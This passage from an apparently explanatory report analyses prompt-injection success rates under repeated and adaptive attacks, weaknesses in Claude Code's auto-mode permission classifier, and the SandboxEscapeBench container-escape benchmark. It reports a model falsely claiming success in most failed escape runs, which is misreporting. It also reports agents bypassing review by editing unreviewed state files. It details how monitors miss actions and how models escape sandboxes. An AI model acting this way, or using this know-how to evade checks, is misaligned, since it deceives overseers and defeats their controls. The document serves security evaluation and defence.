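| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Gray Swan benchmark | about 0.1% | 5–6% after 100 | about 9.5% |
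| Claude Opus 4.8 with thinking, coding | 7.03% | 57.5% after 200 | over 99.9% |

In the coding test, Opus 4.8 resisted all 200 attempts in 17 of the 40 scenarios, although attempts succeeded 7% of the time on average. With thinking on, Opus 4.7 looked safer than Opus 4.8 against an attacker with one chance, but about equally safe against a persistent one. Single attempts on Opus 4.7 succeeded 2.34% of the time, a third of the rate for Opus 4.8, but at least one attack succeeded in 60% of scenarios, slightly more than for Opus 4.8.

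The share of scenarios with at least one successful attack is a coarse measure when there are few scenarios. Anthropic's test of agents that operate a computer through its screen had 14. For Opus 4.8 with thinking, the share with a success within 200 attempts rose from 50.0% to 57.1% when Anthropic switched on extra safeguards. The whole increase came from one scenario, where the attacker succeeded once in 200 attempts with the safeguards and never in 200 without them.

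The formula can also underestimate the attacker's chance of success if the attacker learns from each failure. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, the single-round success rate was 0.32%. At that rate, there would be a 4.7% chance that at least one of fifteen independent attempts succeeded, but the attackers reached 11.43%, presumably because they revised their attacks as they went.

This matters for the Opus 4.7 result because Anthropic's engineers call its 100 attempts "adaptive". According to the Opus 4.8 card, the attacks came from a pool that human red-teamers had built against various models, and Gray Swan picked the ones that had worked on several of them. The set was strong but fixed, and nobody revised the attacks to target Opus 4.7. An attacker who did so might have achieved a success rate above 5–6%.

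An attacker can spread a hundred attempts across many agents, which may be less noticeable than repeatedly sending one company's agent the same sort of message. Anthropic gives the example of an email sent to a thousand inboxes. If each agent that summarised it had an independent 0.1% chance of obeying the hidden instruction, the attacker would have a 63% chance of hijacking at least one, and each recipient would have received only one message.

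### Twelve published defences against adaptive attackers

CAISI tested one model without added defences. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 12 published defences hold up any better. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich. Most of the defences were aimed at prompt injection and the rest at jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden output from a model. Some defences add instructions to the model's prompt, some retrain the model, and others use a separate detector or a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about.

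Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence they tested and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Three of the defences had let through only 1–2% of the ready-made attacks in AgentDojo, but the adapted attacks succeeded against each of the three at least 95% of the time.

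According to Nasr and colleagues, the original evaluations had two flaws. Many reused a fixed list of attacks that had worked on earlier models. Others ran a general-purpose search for attacks, but with little computing power and without adjusting it to the defence. Some developers had also used known attacks to build their defence, so testing it on similar attacks mostly measured memorisation. Nasr and colleagues found that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

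They also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants as a group succeeded every time. A scenario counted as broken if any participant broke it, so the result compares one program with hundreds of people. It shows that a developer who runs only an automated attack will miss weaknesses that people can find, but not that a typical person beats the program.

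The attackers in these tests arguably had unusual advantages. Nasr and colleagues assumed a large computing budget, and in the tests of detectors the attack program could see the detector's confidence score, which a stranger planting text on a web page normally couldn't. They argue that a test should measure the strength of the defence, not the limitations of the attacker, and that nobody should call a defence secure if a cluster of processors can defeat it in a day. Keeping the design secret gave limited protection. Against one defence that relied on a hidden check, the attack succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the design and 95% with it.

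The reply is persuasive about security claims, but it leaves out how hard each defence is to break, which Nasr and colleagues say they weren't trying to find out. A defence that lengthened an attack from an hour to a month would fail their test, but a company might still be glad to have it. They accept something similar about detectors, which they call limited but useful because they can stop unsophisticated attackers.

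All 12 defences depend on a model either behaving well or recognising an attack. AgentDojo includes a different kind of defence, called a tool filter. Before the agent reads any outside data, it chooses the tools it needs for the user's task, and the others become unavailable. An agent asked to summarise emails can then read them but not send any. In the 2024 tests, the filter cut the attack success rate to 7.5%.

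The agent's tools are chosen before it reads the attack text, so the attack can't influence the choice. In 17% of the test cases, the tools needed for the user's task were also sufficient for the attacker's. If the agent chose only the tools it needed, attacks could succeed in at most 17% of these cases, however well they were written. Debenedetti and colleagues note that an attacker could still pick goals that suit the available tools, and that the filter doesn't work when the agent can't tell in advance what it will need. Coding agents would benefit less than email assistants, because a command line alone is enough for most of what an attacker might want.

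### Recent figures that state the number of attempts

Developers now publish some results for repeated attempts, but not consistently. Early in 2026, VentureBeat pointed out that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 and Google's for Gemini 3 didn't show how attack success rates changed with repeated attempts.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026, reports results on a newer Gray Swan benchmark with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. The scenarios cover coding, using other tools and operating a computer through its screen. Its reported rates are the chance that an attacker finds at least one working attack.

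| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another developer, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, had an attack success rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. These rates are much lower than those CAISI measured on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but this test also used a fixed set of attacks.

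Gray Swan took the attacks in this benchmark from public competitions. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts on 13 leading models and found at least one successful attack on every model. Attacks that worked on the more robust models tended to work on the weaker ones too, but not the other way round. A benchmark built from these attacks is hardest on the models that the competitors were attacking. Anthropic therefore reports results only for models that weren't in the competitions, which makes the comparison between them fairer. It also means that nobody wrote the attacks specifically for Fable 5.1.

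The size of the attack set also matters. Opus 5's system card reported an attack success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The Fable 5.1 card lists 4.8% for the same model and number of attempts, after Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its report. Anthropic also changed which safety classifiers were running, so the new attacks may not account for the whole increase.

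The Fable 5.1 card includes a harder test for coding, in which Gray Swan's attack program, Shade, gets 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. Gray Swan trained one version of Shade on those scenarios against earlier Claude models, then trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. The table shows how both versions did against models with thinking on and no extra protection against prompt injection.

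| Model | Older attacker: attempts | Older attacker: scenarios | Stronger attacker: attempts | Stronger attacker: scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 86.87% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 |

Opus 5 looked more than three times as robust as Fable 5 against the older attacker, but slightly less robust against the stronger one. The rise from 11% to 81% that CAISI found was therefore not unique to a weak model from 2024.

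The row for Fable 5.1 includes some answers from the older Opus 4.8, because Anthropic's system passes a request to that model when a classifier suspects hacking. All the successful attacks by the stronger version of Shade were on requests that Opus 4.8 answered, and none were among the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered. This doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the rest, because the classifier had removed the requests that looked most dangerous.

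Anthropic calls the threat model for these coding tests deliberately permissive. Real attackers don't usually get to practise on the exact scenario, and each extra attempt makes detection more likely. These are fair reasons not to treat 56.87% as a forecast for customers. They apply less to open-source projects, because an attacker can copy a project's files and agent instructions and practise on them in private.

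Anthropic also ran the stronger attacker with its probes switched on. These small detectors check incoming material for planted instructions before the model acts on it. They cut the success rate against Fable 5.1 from 56.87% of attempts to 12.80%, so most attackers with only one try would fail. But the number of scenarios with at least one success fell only from 38 to 36. A developer facing an attacker with 200 tries still has to assume the agent will be hijacked and rely on the sandbox to limit what happens next.

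## Claude Code's permission prompts and the automated check that replaced them

A hijacked agent must still take an action to cause harm, such as running a command or sending a file, and a permission check can block that action. At first, Claude Code's users decided whether to allow such actions. Since August 2026, a second language model has made most of these decisions by default, in a setting called auto mode. Failure rates in published tests of auto mode range from zero to 81%, largely because the testers chose very different actions.

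### How human approval worked

Claude Code could originally read files without approval but needed it for every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Anthropic expected this to work because most users were developers, who could read a shell command and judge its risk.

A developer whose agent was fixing the date-handling test might have to stop other work three times, to approve running the tests, installing a library and running the tests again. Within weeks, Anthropic noticed approval fatigue, meaning that the more prompts users saw, the less attention they paid to each one. Users approved about 93% of prompts. Anthropic then added the sandbox, which let the agent run many commands without asking and cut the number of prompts by 84%. The approval rate stayed high and had reached 97% by the time Anthropic published *Auto mode is now the default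 in Claude Code* (2026).

A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If one proposed command in a thousand is dangerous, an attentive user who rejects only the dangerous ones will still approve 99.9%. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work, but only 3% of individual permission requests. That comparison is also weak evidence of carelessness, because people reject plans for many reasons besides danger.

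In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that approved some shell commands in advance. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% had rules broad enough to have the same effect. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. Without an automated check, many users would realistically have had no check.

An attentive user can also approve a harmful action if the prompt doesn't show what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of those 105 and uninformative prompts in 31, with some overlap. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

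For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about such decisions. How closely people examined a request depended on how much they trusted the agent, how important the task was and how much time they had. Salerno and colleagues advise developers of these tools not to treat repeated approvals as a sign of a lasting preference, because the approvals may only reflect fatigue.

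Anthropic reports that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) discusses this pattern alongside older research showing that people pay less attention to repeated warnings. Watching for trouble and interrupting may be a better use of attention than answering every prompt, but it works only if the user notices the problem before the harmful command has finished.

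### How auto mode decides

According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic tuned the check mainly to catch agents that do more than the user wanted or misjudge how much damage an action could do. It used cases from its own staff's work. In one case, a user told an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it.

Each action the agent proposes goes through up to three steps, described in Anthropic's *Permission modes*:

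1. Claude Code applies the user's own rules. A deny rule blocks the action and a narrow allow rule lets it run. Auto mode sets aside allow rules that would permit almost any program, since these would exempt the most dangerous commands from review.
2. Reading files and editing files in the project folder can go ahead without review, with exceptions for protected locations and for the first read outside the folder. Developers can inspect and undo project edits through version control.
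3. Nearly everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to the classifier, a language model that allows or blocks the action.

In the March 2026 design, the classifier worked in two stages. The first answered only yes or no and was instructed to "err on the side of blocking". If it flagged an action, the second stage reviewed the same material and reasoned in writing before deciding. Most actions passed the first stage, so the slower second stage rarely ran.

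The classifier received the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Anthropic removed the explanations so that an agent couldn't use them to get a dangerous action approved. Leaving out the tool results kept instructions planted in them from reaching the classifier. Suppose a web page contains an instruction to send a password file to a stranger. The classifier doesn't receive the page, but it can detect that the agent is about to send passwords to an address the user didn't mention.

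This design withholds some useful context from the classifier. If an agent cancels a job by its number, the classifier can't distinguish a number the agent found in a search from one it made up. The agent still reads the web page, so Anthropic also runs its probes for planted instructions, which add a warning to suspicious material.

The classifier compares each action with rules against things like destroying data, sending it outside the company, weakening security and skipping a required review. It then considers whether the user authorised the action. A request to "clean up my branches" (separate lines of work on the same code) doesn't authorise the agent to delete them in bulk. In one case at Anthropic, a user asked for read-only access to billing data and the agent tried to assign a role with full administrative control. Auto mode blocked the action because it went far beyond the request.

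When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, an interactive session goes back to asking the user.

Users can also set limits in conversation, for example by telling the agent not to publish code until they have reviewed it. The classifier treats such a limit as a reason to block actions that would break it. However, it rereads the limit from the conversation at every check, so Anthropic warns that the limit can be lost when Claude Code condenses a long conversation. A deny rule stays in force even after the conversation is condensed.

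### The first published error rates

Anthropic tested the March version on three sets of actions. A false alarm is a harmless action that the check blocks, and a miss is a dangerous one that it allows.

| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 actions from staff use | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that exceeded the user's request | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
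| 1,000 invented attempts to send out data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed most of the false alarms but let through more dangerous actions. Anthropic had a practical reason to accept this, since the user has to answer prompts again once the agent reaches the limit of 20 blocks. With a false alarm rate of 8.5%, an agent doing only harmless work would reach that limit after about 235 checked actions, compared with about 5,000 at 0.4%.

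The 17% miss rate is imprecise because it is based on only 52 actions. If the check missed nine of them, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 9% to 30%. The sample also omits dangerous actions that nobody noticed, because Anthropic collected it from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorised by the user. For instance, it might detect that an agent was about to overwrite a project's history but treat the user's vague request to tidy up as permission. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

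### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Later evidence comes from customer sessions in May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious from a score of 7 out of 10, the level of deleting rows from a live company database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

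These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic's post doesn't give the flagging rates, so they don't show how often each mode leads to harm overall. Suppose the safety systems flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions. Then about 6.3 manual sessions and 7.2 auto mode sessions per 10,000 would be harmful, so auto mode would have the higher overall rate despite its lower percentage.

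Users also chose their own mode, so the comparison, though encouraging, can't separate the effect of the check from differences in who used each mode and for what. Cautious people may have preferred manual approval, or people may have switched to it for risky work. Longer unattended tasks may also have given agents in auto mode more chances to do harm, which would make the result more impressive.

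### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic also ran a controlled experiment, which measures attention much more directly than an approval rate does. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic then compared the testers' decisions with auto mode's decisions on the same commands.

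| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89%. Both missed the same 110 commands, which were 10.4% of the total. Requiring a tester's approval as well as auto mode's would therefore have lowered the miss rate only from 11.0% to 10.4%.

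That is a smaller gain than the testers' catch rate would suggest. If their mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it allowed, but they caught six. Some commands were apparently hard for both to catch. The extra review would also have required people to answer every prompt in every session, which had already worn out their attention.

The testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but the drop may overstate how much any one person's attention declined, because the people who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

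Testers on a vendor's system had no work of their own to lose, so they may have been more careless than developers using their own machines. But they knew someone was evaluating them, and the commands were clearly dangerous. The obvious danger probably helped auto mode too, since its known weakness was judging whether a user had consented to an action.

People did much better in another experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without professional software backgrounds to supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, purchases and similar tasks. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action, another relied on an automated reviewer, and a third set standing rules for four types of consequence, such as spending money or deleting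 something.

Yan's figures imply that individual approval blocked around 60% of the unrequested actions, the automated reviewer 54% and the standing rules 40%. The rules blocked the smallest share largely because participants usually chose "ask" instead of "allow" or "never", and then approved the action when asked. Participants in the standing-rules group had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead.

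The automated reviewer in this study wasn't Claude Code's, so the experiment doesn't contradict Anthropic's result for auto mode. It does show that the 13.6% figure doesn't hold for human review in general. Yan's participants saw at most 18 prompts, which described actions in everyday terms. A coding agent can produce hundreds, many of which show a command whose effects the reader has to work out.

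### Requests with unclear limits

The tester study used plainly dangerous commands. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on cases where the danger depended on exactly what the user had authorised. They wrote 128 requests to cancel computing jobs, delete old branches, restart services or remove stored files. A typical request was to cancel a stale job for a certain ticket in an environment that also contained other people's similarly named jobs. Fixed rules defined which items each request covered.

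Agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 253 actions that changed something. Of these, 142 were unsafe because they affected items outside the user's authority. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142, a miss rate of 81.0%.

| Actions | Unsafe | Unsafe but allowed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by the classifier | 91 | 64 | 70.3% |
| Edits in the project folder, not reviewed | 51 | 51 | 100% |
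| All | 142 | 115 | 81.0% |

The edits went unreviewed because auto mode's second step treats changes inside the project folder as routine and easy to undo. In this test, the folder also held the files that recorded the state of jobs and storage. When the usual command wasn't available, agents often edited those files directly. Ji and colleagues think the agents were using whatever tool was available, not trying to evade the check.

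This arrangement inflated the total, because two-thirds of the misses came from the task of deleting stored files, and most of those were edits to one state file. A real cloud storage service wouldn't normally let an agent delete objects by editing a text file in a project folder, although some companies manage infrastructure through such files. Without this task, auto mode still missed 37 of 58 unsafe actions, or 64%, far above 17%.

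Ji and colleagues attribute the difference to the workload. Anthropic's 52 actions were cases from ordinary use where an agent had accidentally gone too far. The 128 requests deliberately put authorised and unauthorised items side by side, so the classifier had to identify exactly which ones the user meant. It often couldn't, because it doesn't see the search results that show who owns what. Ji and colleagues say the comparison shows how much a miss rate depends on the workload, not that Anthropic measured it wrongly.

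Both studies changed the distribution of tasks $D$ in the average-case formula, and neither included an adversary. A company whose staff give vague instructions about shared systems should expect more misses than the 17% suggests, but it can't work out its own rate from either study.

Making the classifier more cautious would not solve this, because it already blocked 31.9% of the safe actions it reviewed. When requests involved production systems, it caught more unsafe actions but also blocked many more safe ones. Overall, agents completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% without any permission check. These results date from April 2026, and Anthropic has since changed the classifier's model and rules.

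### Commands that hide their effects

A command can be easy to read without showing what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that clears out old build files and rebuilds a program. In one project it deletes only temporary files, but in another, with different build instructions, it deletes the source code. A check that looks only at the command can't distinguish the two cases.

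Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which a tool the user had asked the agent to run would also delete or overwrite a protected file. Each task had a harmless version with the same request and command. They also used 682 tasks from an existing benchmark, SABER, covering planted instructions, agent mistakes and requests that were dangerous in context. They compared auto mode with their own system, Caper, which runs each command in a disposable copy of the environment without network access. A model then reads a report of what the command did and decides whether to keep or discard the changes.

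| Check used in Claude Code | Harm in SABER tasks | Harm where a tool hid it | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |

Wu and colleagues ran auto mode's rules and procedure with other companies' models as both agent and classifier, so Anthropic's product might produce different figures. But both rows used the same models, so the difference in the hidden-tool tasks is good evidence that observing a command's effects helps. However strict its instructions were, the classifier had no evidence of the hidden effect to judge.

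Caper also has limitations. A program may behave differently on another run, and neither benchmark included an attacker who had studied Caper and tried to mislead it. The trial run also has to take place inside a sandbox, because blocking a command after it has sent a password to an outside server would be too late.

### Apollo Research's attacks before and after hardening

Anthropic also hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to look for weaknesses. In a two-week pilot, Apollo inserted invented harmful actions into records of real coding sessions and checked whether auto mode would block them. The actions covered general failures, data theft and threats to safety measures. Anthropic received a set of the successful attacks and strengthened the classifier, mostly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public.

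Apollo then tested the new version on attacks it had held back from Anthropic. The classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed, but now missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across the shared and held-out attacks together, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The held-out attacks make this result more convincing, because Anthropic hadn't seen them and so couldn't have fixed those cases specifically. But the 7% also includes the shared attacks, so the miss rate on new attacks may be somewhat higher. If the miss rate on held-out attacks also started at 12%, the changes reported above would bring it to about 7.8%.

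Anthropic cautions that the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, and that 7% isn't an estimate for ordinary use. It also isn't a worst-case rate, because the retest used a held-out set of attacks rather than an adaptive attacker.

Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) gives no miss rates but describes choices involved in designing any such check. One is when to intervene. Blocking a risky change as soon as the agent writes it may stop harmless work, while waiting until the agent runs or publishes it leaves fewer chances to catch it. Another is how much to show the check. More context helps it judge an action, but also costs more and can expose it to planted instructions. Anthropic's improvements after the pilot gave the check slightly more context, in the form of facts that Claude Code could look up itself.

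### No successes in 720 attempts

The most favourable result concerns prompt injection. Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to run 72 attack scenarios, ten times each, against Claude Code in July 2026. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as theft of sensitive data or financial fraud. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

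Zero observed failures doesn't mean a failure rate of zero. If each of $n$ independent attempts succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no successes is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For 720 independent attempts, the bound is 0.42%. Any higher success rate would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time.

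But the ten attempts at each scenario aren't independent. They use the same planted text and task, so an agent that ignores the text once will probably ignore it again. If all ten attempts at a scenario always had the same result, the test would amount to 72 observations, and the bound would be 4.1%.

The truth probably lies in between. Survey statisticians handle repeated observations with an effective sample size. If $\rho$ is the correlation between two attempts at the same scenario, then

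$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{720}{1+9\rho}.$$

| Correlation between attempts | Effective sample size | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 720 | 0.42% |
| 0.5 | 131 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 72 | 4.1% |

The middle row is only an illustration, because a test with no successes gives no way to estimate the correlation. Pooling the results for the three Claude models wouldn't help much, since all three faced the same 72 scenarios. The Decoder reports that the Opus 5 system card also found no successes across 129 browser scenarios with auto mode switched on. Counting each scenario once gives an upper bound of 2.3%.

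All these bounds assume the scenarios are a random sample of the attacks that matter, and they don't apply to attacks outside the population sampled. Trajectory Labs had also optimised its attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that wasn't among those tested. The attacks still worked on some systems, and 5.83% of attempts succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex with an automated reviewer. But nobody had tuned the attacks to the newer Claude models or to auto mode, and tuning made a very large difference in the hijacking tests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 5.

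The test also provides very little evidence of what auto mode contributed, because the models themselves resisted nearly all the attacks. With permission checks off and no additional safeguards, the success rate against Anthropic's latest models averaged 0.09%. If that average covers the same three models with 720 attempts each, two of 2,160 attempts succeeded, and auto mode could have prevented only those two. Measuring its effect would require attacks that get past the models more often.

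In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, Willison (2026) relayed a security researcher's report that an attack outside the tested set had succeeded against auto mode.

### Whether auto mode is safe enough

Anthropic said in March that whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on the alternative. It said auto mode was a substantial improvement for people who had switched off permission checks, but "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviewed every action. In August, Anthropic was more confident, saying that auto mode matched or beat manual review on every measure tested. It still recommended that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and its current documentation says that auto mode "does not guarantee safety".

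These positions are compatible because the August comparison is with typical reviewers, who approve almost everything. The tester study supports that claim well. Neither that study nor the flagged sessions measured a rested expert checking a few important commands, so removing such a person because of the 13.6% figure would be a mistake.

Willison (2026), in a post also called *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people for approval. But he pointed out that blocking 89% of dangerous commands still lets 11% through, and he worried more about prompt injection than about accidents. Cat Wu of Anthropic had told him in July that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack", but he wanted more independent confirmation. He couldn't see how any version of auto mode would protect an agent whose task seemed to require installing a package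 that turned out to be malicious.

That doubt is hard to resolve with a better classifier alone, because installing packages is a normal part of coding and the harm would be in code that might never reach the classifier. After the August attack, Willison repeated his earlier advice to put a sandbox around the agent.

Anthropic also describes auto mode as one layer of defence inside a sandbox, "not a substitute for one". Auto mode and the sandbox are separate settings in Claude Code, so a session can run in auto mode without a sandbox.

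## SandboxEscapeBench: telling models to escape a container

If a permission check lets a harmful command through, the sandbox has to limit the damage. Many agents work in containers, and an agent that escapes its container may be able to reach everything else on the machine. Researchers from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built the benchmark SandboxEscapeBench to measure how well models can escape containers when told to. AISI announced it in March 2026, and the researchers presented their paper, *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026), at the machine-learning conference ICML.

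In SandboxEscapeBench the model is the attacker, whereas in the hijacking tests it was the attacker's target. The best models in the first round escaped in about half of their runs. A few months later, Claude Mythos Preview escaped at least once in every task.

### A container inside a virtual machine

Testing for escapes is hazardous because a model that passes has got out of its sandbox. The researchers therefore put one sandbox inside another. The model works in a container with a weakness they deliberately added. The container runs inside a virtual machine with no known vulnerabilities, so a model that escapes the container still can't reach real infrastructure.

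A file in the virtual machine, outside the container, holds a short secret text called a flag. The model can run commands in the container and submit answers, and a run counts as a success only if the model submits the flag. In hacking contests, this format is called "capture the flag".

Checking for a flag means that nobody has to rely on the model's own account of what it did. DeepSeek-R1, an openly available Chinese model, falsely claimed success in 87% of its failed runs and submitted an average of 21 wrong flags per run. Another model judging the runs from their transcripts might have counted some of these failures as successes.

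AISI published tools for sandboxing its evaluations in August 2025. At that time it was mainly worried about agents damaging infrastructure by accident, but it was increasingly running tests in which agents tried to escape on purpose. According to AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, SandboxEscapeBench is the first benchmark to systematically test agents' ability to escape. Inspect Evals' *SandboxBench* is a smaller test with eight container escapes. It also has three challenges about sending data past a network filter and four about finding planted credentials, which SandboxEscapeBench does not set out to measure.

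### Eighteen tasks at five levels

The 18 tasks cover three layers of software. Four involve orchestration, the software that starts and manages containers across many machines. Eight involve the engine or runtime that creates and runs each container, and six involve the kernel underneath. Some weaknesses are configuration mistakes, such as giving a container far more privileges than it needs. Others are bugs that updates have since fixed.

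A security expert rated each task from 1 to 5 and estimated how long it would take someone familiar with container escapes.

| Level | Tasks | What the task requires | Estimated time for an expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Using an obvious configuration mistake | under 10 minutes |
| 2 | 3 | Applying a well-known technique | 10–30 minutes |
| 3 | 7 | Specific knowledge or several steps | 30 minutes to 2 hours |
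| 4 | 2 | Research or an attack in several stages | 30 minutes to about 1 hour |
| 5 | 3 | Deep understanding of the system | 1–2 hours |

Two more experts rated the tasks independently. Any two of the three experts gave the same rating to 9 to 11 of the 18 tasks, and their ratings never differed by more than two levels. The levels are therefore a reasonable guide to how hard the tasks are for people, though the order of difficulty was different for models on some tasks.

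The public tasks use only known kinds of vulnerability. AISI keeps a private set of tasks for its own evaluations, partly for security and partly to protect the integrity of the test.

### The threat model and what it leaves out

The adversary is a motivated agent that can run any command inside the container. Its goal is to read the flag. It knows that it is in a container, what kind of machine is outside and where the flag is, but it has to find the weakness itself. The researchers told each model that it was an authorised security tester, which removed one reason to refuse.

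The benchmark doesn't cover escaping from the virtual machine or anything an agent might do after reading the flag. Monitoring was minimal, so a success shows that a model could find and use a weakness when it didn't need to avoid detection.

The researchers also gave the models fairly simple software. They suggest that agents with lasting memory, web search or improved planning tools might do better, so the results could understate what a well-equipped attacker could achieve even within this threat model.

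The benchmark measures how well AI models can escape through flaws that the researchers chose, so it doesn't show whether any particular company's sandbox is secure. In the worst-case formula, it helps to show which strategies belong in $S_B$ when the adversary is a current AI model. A company needs to know this before deciding whether it can accept a known flaw.

### First results with 2.5 million tokens

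The researchers tested nine models and planned to run each one five times on each task. They obtained 803 of the 810 planned runs. Each run had a budget of 2.5 million tokens, and many cost about a dollar.

OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded in 50% of its runs, with a 95% confidence interval of 40% to 60%, and Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 49%. Both escaped every time on levels 1 and 2 and about 41% of the time on level 3. Smaller models did much worse, with Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeding in 18% of runs and GPT-5 nano in 10%.

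AISI's announcement reported no success on the hardest tasks. The paper's appendix also shows none at level 4, but at level 5 it lists two successes by Opus 4.5 in five runs of one kernel task. While developing the benchmark, the researchers had seen Opus 4.5 solve this task through a flaw other than the one they intended, which may explain the discrepancy.

The paper also gives three overall success rates for Opus 4.5: 0.49 in the main results, 0.52 (0.42 to 0.63) in the appendix, and 0.56 in a later update. The first two probably differ because errors interrupted some runs. The intervals in the appendix imply a total of 84 runs instead of 90, and 44 successes would be a rate of 0.52 in 84 runs or 0.49 in 90.

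The 56% seems to be the share of tasks that Opus 4.5 solved at least once, rather than its success rate per run. According to the appendix, it solved 10 of the 18 tasks at least once, which is 56%. The update compares this figure with the same measure for Mythos Preview, but describes both as shares of "samples", its word for runs. A reader who took 56% as the success rate per run would slightly overestimate Opus 4.5 and misread the comparison.

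The researchers also tested GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 after telling them what kind of weakness the container had. With fewer than 100,000 tokens, this hint greatly sped up both models, so their main difficulty early on was finding the weakness rather than using it. With larger budgets, the hint roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success rate on hard tasks but made little difference to GPT-5. The researchers suspect that GPT-5 learned useful things from exploring the container and that the hint narrowed its search too early.

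A real agent could get such a hint from a planted instruction or from documentation of the container's setup, so a company can't rely on the search taking long.

### Refusals can hide ability

GPT-5.2 was newer than GPT-5 but succeeded in only 27% of runs (19% to 37%). The researchers suggest that changes in training may have made it worse at working as an agent, but they couldn't check this because they had no details of that training.

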